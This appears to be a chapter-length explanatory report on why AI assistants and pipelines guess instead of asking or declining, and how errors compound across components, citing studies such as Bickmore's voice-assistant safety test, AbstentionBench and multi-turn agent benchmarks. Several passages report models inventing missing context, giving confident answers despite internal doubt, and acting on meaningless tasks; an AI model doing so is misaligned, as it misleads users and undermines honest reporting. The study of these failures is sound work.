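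These averages depend on how often the usual meaning is the right one. Haiku answered as if the last event had changed nothing, which might work well on logs where most events are trivial but failed on logs where every hidden event mattered. Similarly, a service that works well for typical users can repeatedly fail one person, for instance if Ana's lamp runs on a timer and she always means the fan.

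In practice, a guarantee covers only the situations engineers have considered, because hardly any action is correct in every conceivable one. Ana may have been talking to her son, for example, or the fan may be cooling a machine that must stay on. Heng concedes that no procedure can protect against a variable that nobody included.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, warns that too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. Agents also ask too little. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 runs only because the task description was incomplete or contradictory, and it asked no question in 59 of them. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Suppose a question takes Ana five seconds to answer and a wrong guess takes her thirty seconds to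 correct. A guess that is right 90% of the time then loses three seconds on average, so guessing is better. If the mistake instead sends a wrong date to four colleagues and takes ten minutes to sort out, even a guess that is right 99% of the time loses six seconds on average, so the service should ask.

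## Why do these services give nonsensical answers instead of asking or declining?

A service that lacks a fact it needs to answer can abstain, either by declining or by asking a question first. Assistants often guess instead, and the problem is older than voice assistants. John McCarthy's lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives an early example.

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, applied hand-written rules to the answers and recommended antibiotics. It scored about as well as experts in bacterial diseases on its intended task. But if a physician reported the cholera bacterium in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely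 have died of cholera long before the course ended.

MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no entry for illness or death, so no rule could compare the length of a treatment with the speed of a disease. MYCIN did decline inputs that were missing from its vocabulary. If a physician named a bacterium that researchers had identified only after MYCIN was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". According to the abstract of a later McCarthy lecture, held in the SAILDART archive, it returned the same message when told that the patient was dead. The cholera bacterium was in its vocabulary, so the rules ran as usual.

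McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. In a combined service, a component's answer often goes to another component, which has no such knowledge and passes the answer on.

### A classifier that has to pick something

An out-of-scope request is one that engineers built none of a service's components to handle. Intent classifiers, which choose among the actions that developers have prepared, deal with such requests badly because of how they work. A typical classifier calculates a score zᵢ for each of its n intents and converts the scores into probabilities:

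pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its categories add up to 1 whatever the input is. If Ana asks a banking assistant how her sports teams are doing, the classifier still divides all the probability among transfers, balances and lost cards, and a simple assistant acts on whichever gets the largest share.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens. Its dataset contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, and 1,200 similar-sounding requests that fit none of them. The paper tested three remedies: adding a 151st class trained on out-of-scope examples, rejecting any request whose highest probability fell below a threshold, and first using a separate classifier to decide whether a request was in scope. The table gives the results for BERT,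 a language model from 2018 that was the most accurate on known intents.

| Remedy | Known intents classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier in front, smaller training set | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier in front, with added Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

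The best classifier recognized only 66% of the out-of-scope requests, so at least a third of them would have received an unrelated answer. More examples of such requests helped, but they were hard to produce. When Larson and colleagues asked writers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, because checking that a request fits none of 150 intents takes expert knowledge of all of them. These percentages describe older systems, and language models have replaced such classifiers in many newer assistants. But a router that must name one component from a fixed list will still pick one when none fits, unless the list includes "none".

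### What voice assistants did with medical questions

Wrong answers to out-of-scope requests can be dangerous. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people question Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory. For each assistant, participants received two medication problems and one emergency, asked about them in their own words, and then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the possible harm.

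Participants settled on an action within five minutes in 168 of 394 tasks. Of these actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. The assistants differed greatly.

| Assistant | Tasks that ended without an action | Tasks that ended in a potentially harmful action | Median satisfaction, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 91.9% | 1.4% | 1 |
| Google Assistant | 55.8% | 15.5% | 4 |
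| Siri | 22.4% | 20.9% | 6 |

One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri replied that it had set a "chronic back pain" alarm for ten o'clock. It had apparently classified the question as a request to set an alarm and used part of the sentence as the alarm's name. The participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten.

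In another case, the participant left out important context while adapting to the assistant. Asked to imagine an elderly man who clutches his chest and collapses, the participant described the event to Siri, which garbled the sentence and returned useless search results. The participant then asked a simpler question, what to do if someone falls down, and got sensible advice about falls, such as keeping the man still. But the new question didn't mention the clutched chest, which pointed to a heart attack. Bickmore and colleagues examined 44 harmful cases in detail and found that 24 had begun with a complete and correct question.

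The harm rates describe worst cases. The judges rated the most serious outcome that an action could lead to, and the researchers deliberately wrote tasks beyond the assistants' abilities. Nearly half of the participants had only tried an assistant "a few times", and another 41% had never used one. But they could find out what the assistants could do only by trying them, as most people do.

### Doubts that go missing

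The threshold that Larson and colleagues tried works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among the requests to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% of its choices should be correct. Ordinary training on known intents does not ensure this for requests that belong to none of them. With 100 training examples per intent, a threshold on the probabilities of Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, caught 31.2% of the out-of-scope requests. With 50 examples per intent it caught 1.0%, and with uneven numbers of examples it caught none. The researchers chose the threshold by the same procedure each time, so a threshold that works for one version of a classifier may be useless after the next round of training.

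A well-calibrated score is also useless if the interface drops it, as when the speech recogniser passed on "Tuesday" without its score of 0.48. Similarly, many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, but the next component or the user may receive only the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Reasoning models often expressed doubt about such questions in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to explicitly refuse the unsolvable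 ones.

A harness could search the reasoning for doubts and stop the answer if it finds any. But when Kirichenko and colleagues scored the reasoning along with the answer, they also flagged more questions that the model should have answered. This problem was worst for models such as s1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length.

### A search that always finds something

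A search component scores documents by how well they match a query and returns the best few, even if none contains the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had a room 404 that supposedly gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause this error will rank high because it is closely related to the question, but it does not name the laboratory.

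The documents supplied with a question often don't settle the answer. Joren and colleagues sampled questions from Musique, a data set of questions that require combining several facts. By the sufficient-context test, 55.4% of the sampled questions came with documents that didn't settle the answer. Supplying documents also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

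A search component is meant to reduce refusals, and overall accuracy did improve. But when the documents were insufficient, Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 66.1% of questions wrongly, compared with 10.2% without any documents, according to Rashtchian and Juan. Part of that gap may arise because questions whose answers are hard to find are probably harder in general. Still, related text seems to make a model more likely to answer, even when the text doesn't support an answer.

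Alexa's "penny challenge" shows what can happen when a service reads a search result aloud. In December 2021, Kristin Livdahl and her ten-year-old daughter were doing physical challenges at home when the girl asked their Amazon Echo speaker for one, according to Livdahl's account in Complex's *Amazon's Alexa Challenged a 10-Year-Old Girl to Put Penny on Live Plug*. Alexa replied with something it had found on the website ourcommunitynow.com, telling her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and "touch a penny to the exposed prongs", The Jerusalem Post reported. The stunt, which can cause an electric shock or a fire, had begun circulating on TikTok about a year earlier, according to KIRO 7.

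The wording of the reply suggests how Alexa produced it. Probably no skill for exercises took the request, so Alexa passed it to a web search. The query can have contained little more than the word "challenge", which on the web in 2021 often meant a social-media stunt. The search returned a page about one, another component extracted the instructions, and a template put the site's name in front of them. Each step produced what the next one needed. But when Alexa turned the girl's spoken request into a search query, it lost the facts that she was ten and that "challenge" meant a bit of exercise. A query made up of her words had no place for her age or the family's earlier games.

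The speaker gave the girl one extract, phrased as an instruction. A text search would have shown her several results in context, and perhaps an adult would have noticed the problem. Amazon apologised and said it had fixed the error, but fixing one known answer does little to show how often Alexa reads out other unsuitable passages.

### A writer that trusts its material

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. A language model writes these short answers from the pages that Google's ranking system has found, and they appear above the search results. Within days, users were sharing an overview that recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

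Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, helps explain how the error happened. A user asks about cheese that won't stick. The ranking system finds a discussion forum, which Google considers a good source of first-hand advice on many subjects. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traces some of the odd answers to comments that were about ten years old and written as a spoof. The language model receives the joke as text about cheese, pizza and glue, and writes it up as advice. Google had designed the overviews to show only information that top search results support, but that safeguard couldn't stop the answer because a search result supported it.

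Here the missing fact was that the comment was a joke. A reader of the forum could have inferred this from the thread, but the text the ranking system passed to the language model evidently didn't make it clear enough. In another case, somebody asked how many rocks to eat. Almost nobody had written seriously on the subject, and Google found that its overview had relied on a satirical article republished on the website of a geological software company. Before Google's systems used the article, republication had removed it from the setting that marked it as satire.

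Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of humour and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query, which is a form of abstention. BrightEdge, a marketing company, estimated that the share of searches with an overview had dropped from 84% to 15%, but Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's sample wasn't representative. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue advice still sometimes appeared when people asked about it. Google stated that overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, but it gave no error rate for either, so the changes are hard to assess.

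The model's training helps explain why it did not object to the glue. Suppose developers reward a model with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining, so training with this reward encourages the model to guess.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards explain their most surprising result. They compared two reasoning models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the models they were developed from. Training for reasoning made correct answers more frequent but reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the fields the training had concentrated on. When the researchers made some of these problems unanswerable by deleting the background and leaving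 only the final question, the models often invented the missing background and gave a definite answer.

Allowing s1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Abstention was also almost the same in Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Telling models when not to answer raised abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. The researchers consider this useful in practice but doubt that it teaches a model to reason about uncertainty. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples whose correct answer was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

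### Answering before the request is complete

People often give a request in pieces. Ana might first say "Find me a hotel in Lyon", then add that she is bringing her dog, and then that her employer will pay at most 120 euros. A service that books after the first sentence will probably have to start again.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on such requests in more than 200,000 conversations. They split each of 600 complete instructions into short statements. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and writing tool calls. A simulated user revealed at most one statement per turn, starting with the overall goal. In one word problem, for example, the user first asked when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight, and only later added how many snowballs he made per hour, how many he wanted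 and how quickly they melted.

Scores fell by 39% on average when the models received an instruction split across several messages instead of in one. To check that the splitting hadn't removed information, the researchers also gave the models all the statements at once as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their single-message performance. On tool calls, which combined services depend on, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4 to 33.3, and GPT-4.1 from 94.7 to 62.9.

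The models could still do the tasks some of the time. Their score in the best tenth of attempts dropped by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, guessing at details the user hadn't yet given, and then to build on that solution even when later facts contradicted it. By the last turn, the conversation contained every fact the model needed, but mixed with the model's own earlier assumptions, so the failure was different from one caused by a missing fact.

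Ordinary software can recover some of the lost performance. When each message from the simulated user repeated everything revealed so far, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it got the complete instruction at once. A single recap at the end raised the average to 76.6, but a real service doesn't know which turn will be the last. Unlike many real users, the simulated ones always supplied all the information eventually. Few people spread a request over so many turns, but in a smaller experiment with two models, reliability dropped even when the information came in only two messages.

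### When asking is possible but rare

A component can ask for clarification only if the system is designed to let it. The calendar skill in Ana's assistant had no way to check whether the recogniser had considered another word, and Google shows an AI Overview without first asking the user a question. A voice assistant can ask, but every question lengthens a conversation that should be quicker than using a screen. User ratings can also discourage asking. In a study by Bickmore and colleagues, participants were most satisfied with Siri, which caused the most harm, and least satisfied with Alexa, which caused the least, so a company choosing between those designs by user ratings alone would have chosen the more dangerous one.

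Several tests from 2026 gave language-model agents a way to ask questions and measured whether they used it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* describes an extreme version that replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. Some model responses included an action even after stating that the task was missing. The differences between settings suggest that the surroundings affect whether an agent acts. A page full of products and buttons may prompt an agent to choose one, much as a retrieved passage prompts a model to answer.

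In ordinary tasks with incomplete instructions, whether an agent asks for the missing information depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model in a simulated company, where the models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude's, by which point an agent may have done a good deal of work on a wrong assumption.

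Even the newest models usually go ahead without asking when they are looking for information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation, when the user had requested a chance to review first, but in only 16% when the user had told them to act. So agents can ask regularly when a user requests it, but they are much worse at recognising for themselves that a requirement is missing.

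The software around the model, called the harness, also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes information from 48 tasks, runs them with various pairs of model and harness, and finds that changing the harness can raise one model's success and lower another's. A result for a model in one product therefore may not hold for the same model in another.

Training agents to recognize when to ask seems to help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that teaches agents how valuable a question is. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, its agent asked questions for 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases. Agents using other methods asked about as often but were worse at judging when a question was needed. The method's developers reported these figures from tests on short instructions, so they may not hold for tasks that take an agent an hour.

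### The case against asking more

A service that declined every request would never give a wrong answer, but nobody would use it. In a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, Alexa did almost no harm because it rarely gave participants an answer to act on, and one participant called it "horrible". Ana would also soon start moving her meetings by hand if her assistant responded to her request by asking which calendar, which Thursday and which colleagues she meant.

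Declining whenever the context is insufficient would also lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose documents didn't contain enough information to answer them. Sometimes the model had learned the fact in training or found part of the answer in the documents, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. For agent tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* calls a missing detail "benign" if the agent succeeds without it, for example when a file could go in either of two folders.

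This is a good argument against asking or declining by rule, but it doesn't justify current agents' failure to ask when they should, because they also waste most of the questions they do ask. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Agents also asked more often on tasks that they failed even with the original request (for information tasks, 7.5% against 2.9%), which suggests that some questions reflect general difficulty with the task.

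Asking about a missing requirement didn't always help. On information tasks, the final result met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%) when the agent asked about it, compared with 61% when the original request stated it. On action tasks, the result met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases when the agent asked. These samples are small, and the simulated user limited what an agent could learn by asking. Real users might have given fuller answers, or worse ones, since people don't always know the detail that an agent needs.

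How often a service should decline to answer also depends on what alternatives the user has. If Google omits an overview, the user can still spend a few seconds reading the ordinary search results on the page. A smart speaker that declines gives the user nothing else to consult. Engineers therefore need to set a different threshold for declining in each product, and a speaker's owner may reasonably accept more guesses about music than about medicine.

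## How do errors accumulate from one component to the next?

When a component guesses wrong, the next component usually works from the guess as if it were a fact. This is error propagation, and engineers often estimate its effect with the product rule. Suppose component i gives a correct output with probability pᵢ, errors in different components are independent, and a single error ruins the result. A chain of n components then succeeds with probability

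p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If five components are each right 95% of the time, all five are right on about 77% of requests (0.95⁵). To reach 99% overall, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time, which means cutting its errors from one request in 20 to one in 500.

### What the product rule leaves out

If the errors may depend on each other, the five figures of 95% determine only a range. The worst case is that no two components ever fail on the same request. Each then spoils a different 5% of requests, 25% altogether, and the chain succeeds on 75%. In the best case they all fail on the same 5%, and the chain succeeds on 95%. In general,

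1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

with 0 as the lower bound if the left side is negative. The range widens quickly as the chain grows. For twenty components at 95% each, the product rule gives 36%, but the bounds are 0% and 95%.

Even these bounds assume that a request succeeds exactly when every component is correct. A later component may repair an error, as when the surgical assistant's correction stage turned "city" back into "CT", and enough repairs can lift a service above its upper bound. A correct output can also be useless to the component that receives it. If an address book returns "P. Shah" and the messaging program needs an email address, the message isn't sent even though every component worked correctly. Enough cases like that can push a service below its lower bound.

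### Hard inputs are hard for every component

In 1994, Rayner, Carter and colleagues tested the independence assumption on a system that translated spoken English questions about air travel into Swedish (*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*). They ran 1,001 new utterances through it and had skilled judges assess the output of each phase. When the judges could correct a phase's error, the researchers substituted the right output and restarted the system from there. This let them see how later phases handled the same utterance without the earlier error.

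After speech recognition, the system analysed the sentence's grammar and meaning. A second phase repeated the analysis with a smaller grammar, which was about ten times faster but covered slightly fewer sentences. The last phase produced the Swedish text. Every phase did worse on utterances that had caused trouble in earlier phases, even though it received correct input for them.

| Phase | Success where earlier phases had succeeded | Success where the researchers had corrected an earlier error |
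|---|---|---|
| Linguistic analysis | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| Analysis with the smaller grammar | 92.5% | 74.8% |
| Producing the Swedish | 82.5% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the overall success rates of the four phases gives a predicted failure rate of 53.5% of utterances, but the system actually failed on 46.2%. Rayner and colleagues call this a serious overestimate, though the prediction was only about seven percentage points too high, so multiplying the rates still gives a usable first guess.

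An exact version of the rule does not assume that components fail independently. It multiplies the first component's success rate by the second's rate on requests that the first got right, then by the third's rate on requests that both got right, and so on. Here that gives 0.788 × 0.895 × 0.925 × 0.825, or 53.8%, which is the observed success rate. But engineers can measure these rates only by running the whole chain. The linguistic analysis failed on 15.9% of all the utterances when tested alone on correct transcripts, but on 10.5% of those that the recogniser had passed on correctly, because the recogniser's failures had already removed many of the hard ones.

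Rayner and colleagues think a shared bias towards typical sentences is a more likely explanation for this result than sentence length, since engineers had trained or tuned all the components on similar material. Long sentences are harder for every phase, but when they kept only utterances of up to ten words, the rule overestimated the error rate by slightly more, 19% instead of 16%. If the components did share this bias, today's assistants probably do too. A person with a common name and an ordinary request would then do much better than the product rule suggests, and someone with unusual requests would meet failures at every stage.

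By contrast, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against underestimating errors in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. They study the perception systems of self-driving cars, where cameras and laser sensors feed programs that detect objects and then locate them on the road. A component can make primary errors on good input, or propagated errors because its input was bad. They argue that ignoring propagated errors makes a car look safer than it is.

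The two findings are compatible. The product rule counts a request as lost at the first error, so it cannot underestimate the damage that error does later. A car's perception system runs continuously, and one noisy image need not cause a failure. However, an engineer who measures each stage only on clean images will miss the detection errors that noisy images add. The car also has both a camera and a laser sensor, partly so that one can compensate for the other. If each had an independent error rate of 5%, both would fail at once 0.25% of the time, but if fog defeats both, the figure could be as high as 5%. When the same inputs are difficult for several components, a chain becomes more reliable, but backups and voting schemes become less so.

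Logs rarely show which kind of error occurred. A missed pedestrian looks the same in the logs whether the detector failed on a sharp image or a blurred one. Pan and colleagues therefore use a driving simulator to corrupt the data passed between two stages, for instance by adding noise to an image or deleting some laser measurements, and observe the effect on later stages.

### Passing on more than one guess

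Some of the accumulated error comes from choosing too early. Let x be a recording, z a possible transcript and y an action. A simple pipeline picks the most probable transcript, ẑ, and then the action that is most probable given ẑ. The probability of an action given the recording, however, is a sum over all the transcripts:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|z,x) P(z|x), summed over z.

A pipeline that passes on only the most probable transcript can choose a less probable action. Suppose Ana, on a noisy street, tells her phone to call someone, and the recogniser gives "Call Dawn" a probability of 0.40, "Call Sean" 0.35 and "Call Shaun" 0.25. Her address book has one Dawn and one Sean, and the calling program accepts either spelling of his name. The pipeline passes on "Call Dawn", which is right with probability 0.40. Calling Sean would be right with probability 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, because the other two transcripts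 both refer to him.

When every transcript leads to a different action, summing their probabilities doesn't change which action is most likely. In the earlier example, "Tuesday" at 0.48 still ranks above "Thursday" at 0.45. Passing on both readings helps because a later component can add its own evidence. Suppose the calendar shows that the meeting is already on a Tuesday, and this cuts the odds of "Tuesday" against "Thursday" to a quarter of what they were. The comparison is then 0.12 against 0.45, so "Thursday" is nearly four times as likely.

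The sum depends on well-calibrated probabilities and can require a lot of computation. If each of four components passes on five alternatives for every input it receives, the service must handle 625 combinations. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed a faster approximation for language-processing pipelines. They treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a model of how each stage's output depends on the stages before it, and estimated the most likely final output by random sampling. In Ana's case, a program would draw a transcript at random according to its probability, work out the action, and repeat. Out of 100 draws, about 60 would end in a call to Sean.

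An older solution is for a component to pass on a ranked list instead of a single answer. The 1994 translator's recogniser passed on its five to ten best transcripts, the next component analysed all of them, and a separate module chose the most plausible analysis. The system therefore didn't commit to a transcript until a component with knowledge of grammar had examined the alternatives. The error rates above already include this benefit.

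Ranked lists are wasteful when several words are in doubt. Ten doubtful words with two possible readings each produce 1,024 transcripts. A lattice stores the same information in a network. The points are the gaps between words, and each link is one possible reading of what lies between two points. The lattice needs only 20 links for those ten words, and every path from start to end is one complete transcript.

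*Cascaded Markov Models* (Brants, 1999) uses lattices to find the grammatical structure of German newspaper sentences. The lowest layer labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and each higher layer groups the results of the one below into larger phrases. A layer passes on every hypothesis whose probability is at least P_best/θ, where P_best is the probability of the best hypothesis and θ is a threshold that the engineer sets. At θ = 1, only the best survives. In Ana's call, θ = 1.5 would keep transcripts with a probability of at least 0.27. This would drop "Call Shaun" and leave Dawn ahead of Sean by 0.40 to 0.35. At θ = 2, all three transcripts would survive and Sean would win.

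The higher layers in Brants's system could overrule the lowest one, which raised the accuracy of its word labels by up to 0.3%. Such labellers usually got 96% to 97% of words right at the time, so a gain of that size would remove very roughly a tenth of the remaining errors. Some errors still accumulated even though the layers passed on alternatives. The share of the system's phrases that were correct fell from 91.4% with one layer to 88.3% with nine, though the added layers also attempted more complicated phrases.

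Language models have made it easier to use alternative transcripts, because they can process several at once as plain text. Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, describe a pipeline that runs several speech recognisers on the same recording. A language model merges their transcripts before translation, using the rest of the document as context. Different recognisers may get different words wrong, so together they can supply a reading that no single recogniser's ranked list would include.

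### One model in place of the chain

Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole, so it doesn't have to choose one transcript before translating. It could in principle weigh all the readings of a recording and use the speaker's tone as well. However, it needs recordings with translations to learn from, and these are much scarcer than the data for a pipeline, whose recogniser can learn from recordings with transcripts and whose translator can learn from texts with translations.

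Speech translation has the longest record of comparisons between the two designs. Around 2020, some researchers reported that end-to-end systems had caught up with pipelines or overtaken them. In more recent results, pipelines have again done better. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that pipelines performed best in the 2025 round of IWSLT, a yearly speech translation competition, and that this was one reason the MLLP-VRAIN team entered a pipeline in 2026.

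*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on 16 data sets. Twelve were pipelines that joined a speech recogniser to a language model, four were translation systems that work directly from speech, and six were speech language models, which are language models with a built-in audio encoder. The table gives scores out of 100 on an automatic quality measure for some of these systems when translating from English. FLEURS contains short, clean recordings, CoVoST2 contains sentences that volunteers read aloud, EuroParl-ST contains parliamentary speeches, and WMT contains YouTube clips with background noise.

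| System | Design | FLEURS | CoVoST2 | EuroParl-ST | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary + Aya | Pipeline | 93.6 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |
| Whisper + Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Seamless + Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 66.3 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech language model | 82.2 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 38.0 |

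Papi and colleagues conclude that pipelines are the most reliable choice overall, and that only Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni regularly match or beat the best of them. The gaps between the best pipeline and the best speech model are small, mostly under 2 points on this measure. When two systems differ by 2 points, human judges agree with the ranking about 90% of the time. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

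The three pipelines in the table all use Aya as the translator and differ only in the recogniser. On the clean speech in FLEURS, the pipelines with Whisper and Seamless score the same. On the noisy WMT clips, the one with Seamless scores almost 30 points lower than the one with Whisper, and replacing Aya with either of two other translators barely changes the gap. An engineer who had tested only on clean speech would have had no reason to prefer Whisper, and a better translator would not have made up for choosing Seamless.

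Translating into speech adds another stage. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares two pipelines with two end-to-end systems. When translating into English, Qwen3-Omni produced the best text. On transcripts of the spoken output, however, the two-stage pipeline scored highest, at 0.804, and the three-stage pipeline scored 0.716. The pipelines shared no components, so the extra stage may not explain the lower score. When translating from English, the end-to-end systems sounded more natural, with estimated listener ratings of 4.32 and 3.65 on a five-point scale, against 2.66 and 2.41 for the pipelines.

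Pipelines also depend on good components for the language they handle. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that an end-to-end model for Tibetan dialects translated speech better than pipelines. The model's own developers ran the comparison, but the result is plausible because a pipeline has little advantage in a language that lacks strong separate components.

In most such comparisons, the end-to-end system and the pipeline differ in their language models as well as their architecture. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing the Whisper recogniser with the same language model that each open speech model was built on. The speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline behaved almost identically. When both put a news story in the wrong one of four categories, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of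 these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model, and direct access to the audio had not prevented it.

Billa also examined two of the speech models internally and found the words of the transcript forming in their intermediate calculations. Erasing this text information made the models' answers worse. An end-to-end model can therefore contain something like a transcript, and have some of a pipeline's weaknesses, even though no engineer designed an interface there. Access to tone of voice gave the open models no advantage either, as they did worse than the best pipeline at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as that pipeline on emotions and better on sarcasm (68.1% against 60.0%).

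When background voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences fell by 10.2 points and the pipeline's by 2.6, so Gemini went from slightly ahead to behind. This seems to contradict the simulated phone calls of Bogavelli and colleagues, in which an accent and café noise hurt pipelines more than models that work directly on sound. The difference may come from the tasks, since a sentence can lose a word or two and still sound positive, while one wrong letter makes a booking code useless. Billa also tested different, older systems. A company would have to test both designs on its own kind of call.

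In clean conditions, the three direct models that Bogavelli and colleagues tested responded slightly faster than the best pipelines but were the worst at following company policy. The researchers don't attribute this to the design because they tested so few systems. Assembled systems can differ from one another by more than any of these gaps. In *VAmoS Bench*, two voice agents with the same recogniser, language model and synthesiser but different connecting software completed 71.0% and 70.3% of calls, while an agent built entirely from Nvidia components completed 43.0%. Connection failures account for part of that gap, which was still 22.7 points among answered calls.

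### When a model reads its own mistakes

Replacing a chain of components with one model doesn't remove the chain of steps. An agent that searches a calendar, moves a meeting and writes to four people makes a series of decisions, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the product rule for such a series. If every step has the same success rate p and the model never corrects itself, the rule gives pᵗ for t steps. The longest task that the model completes with probability s therefore has about

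H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For s = 50%, a model that is right on 90% of steps manages about 7, one at 99% about 69, and one at 99.9% about 693. Compounding is usually an argument against long chains, but the formula also shows that a gain of less than one percentage point per step can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 40 and "chair" for −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

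The models became less accurate as the conversation went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again. The decline might have come from the growing length of the conversation, or from earlier mistakes making new ones more likely. To separate these two explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

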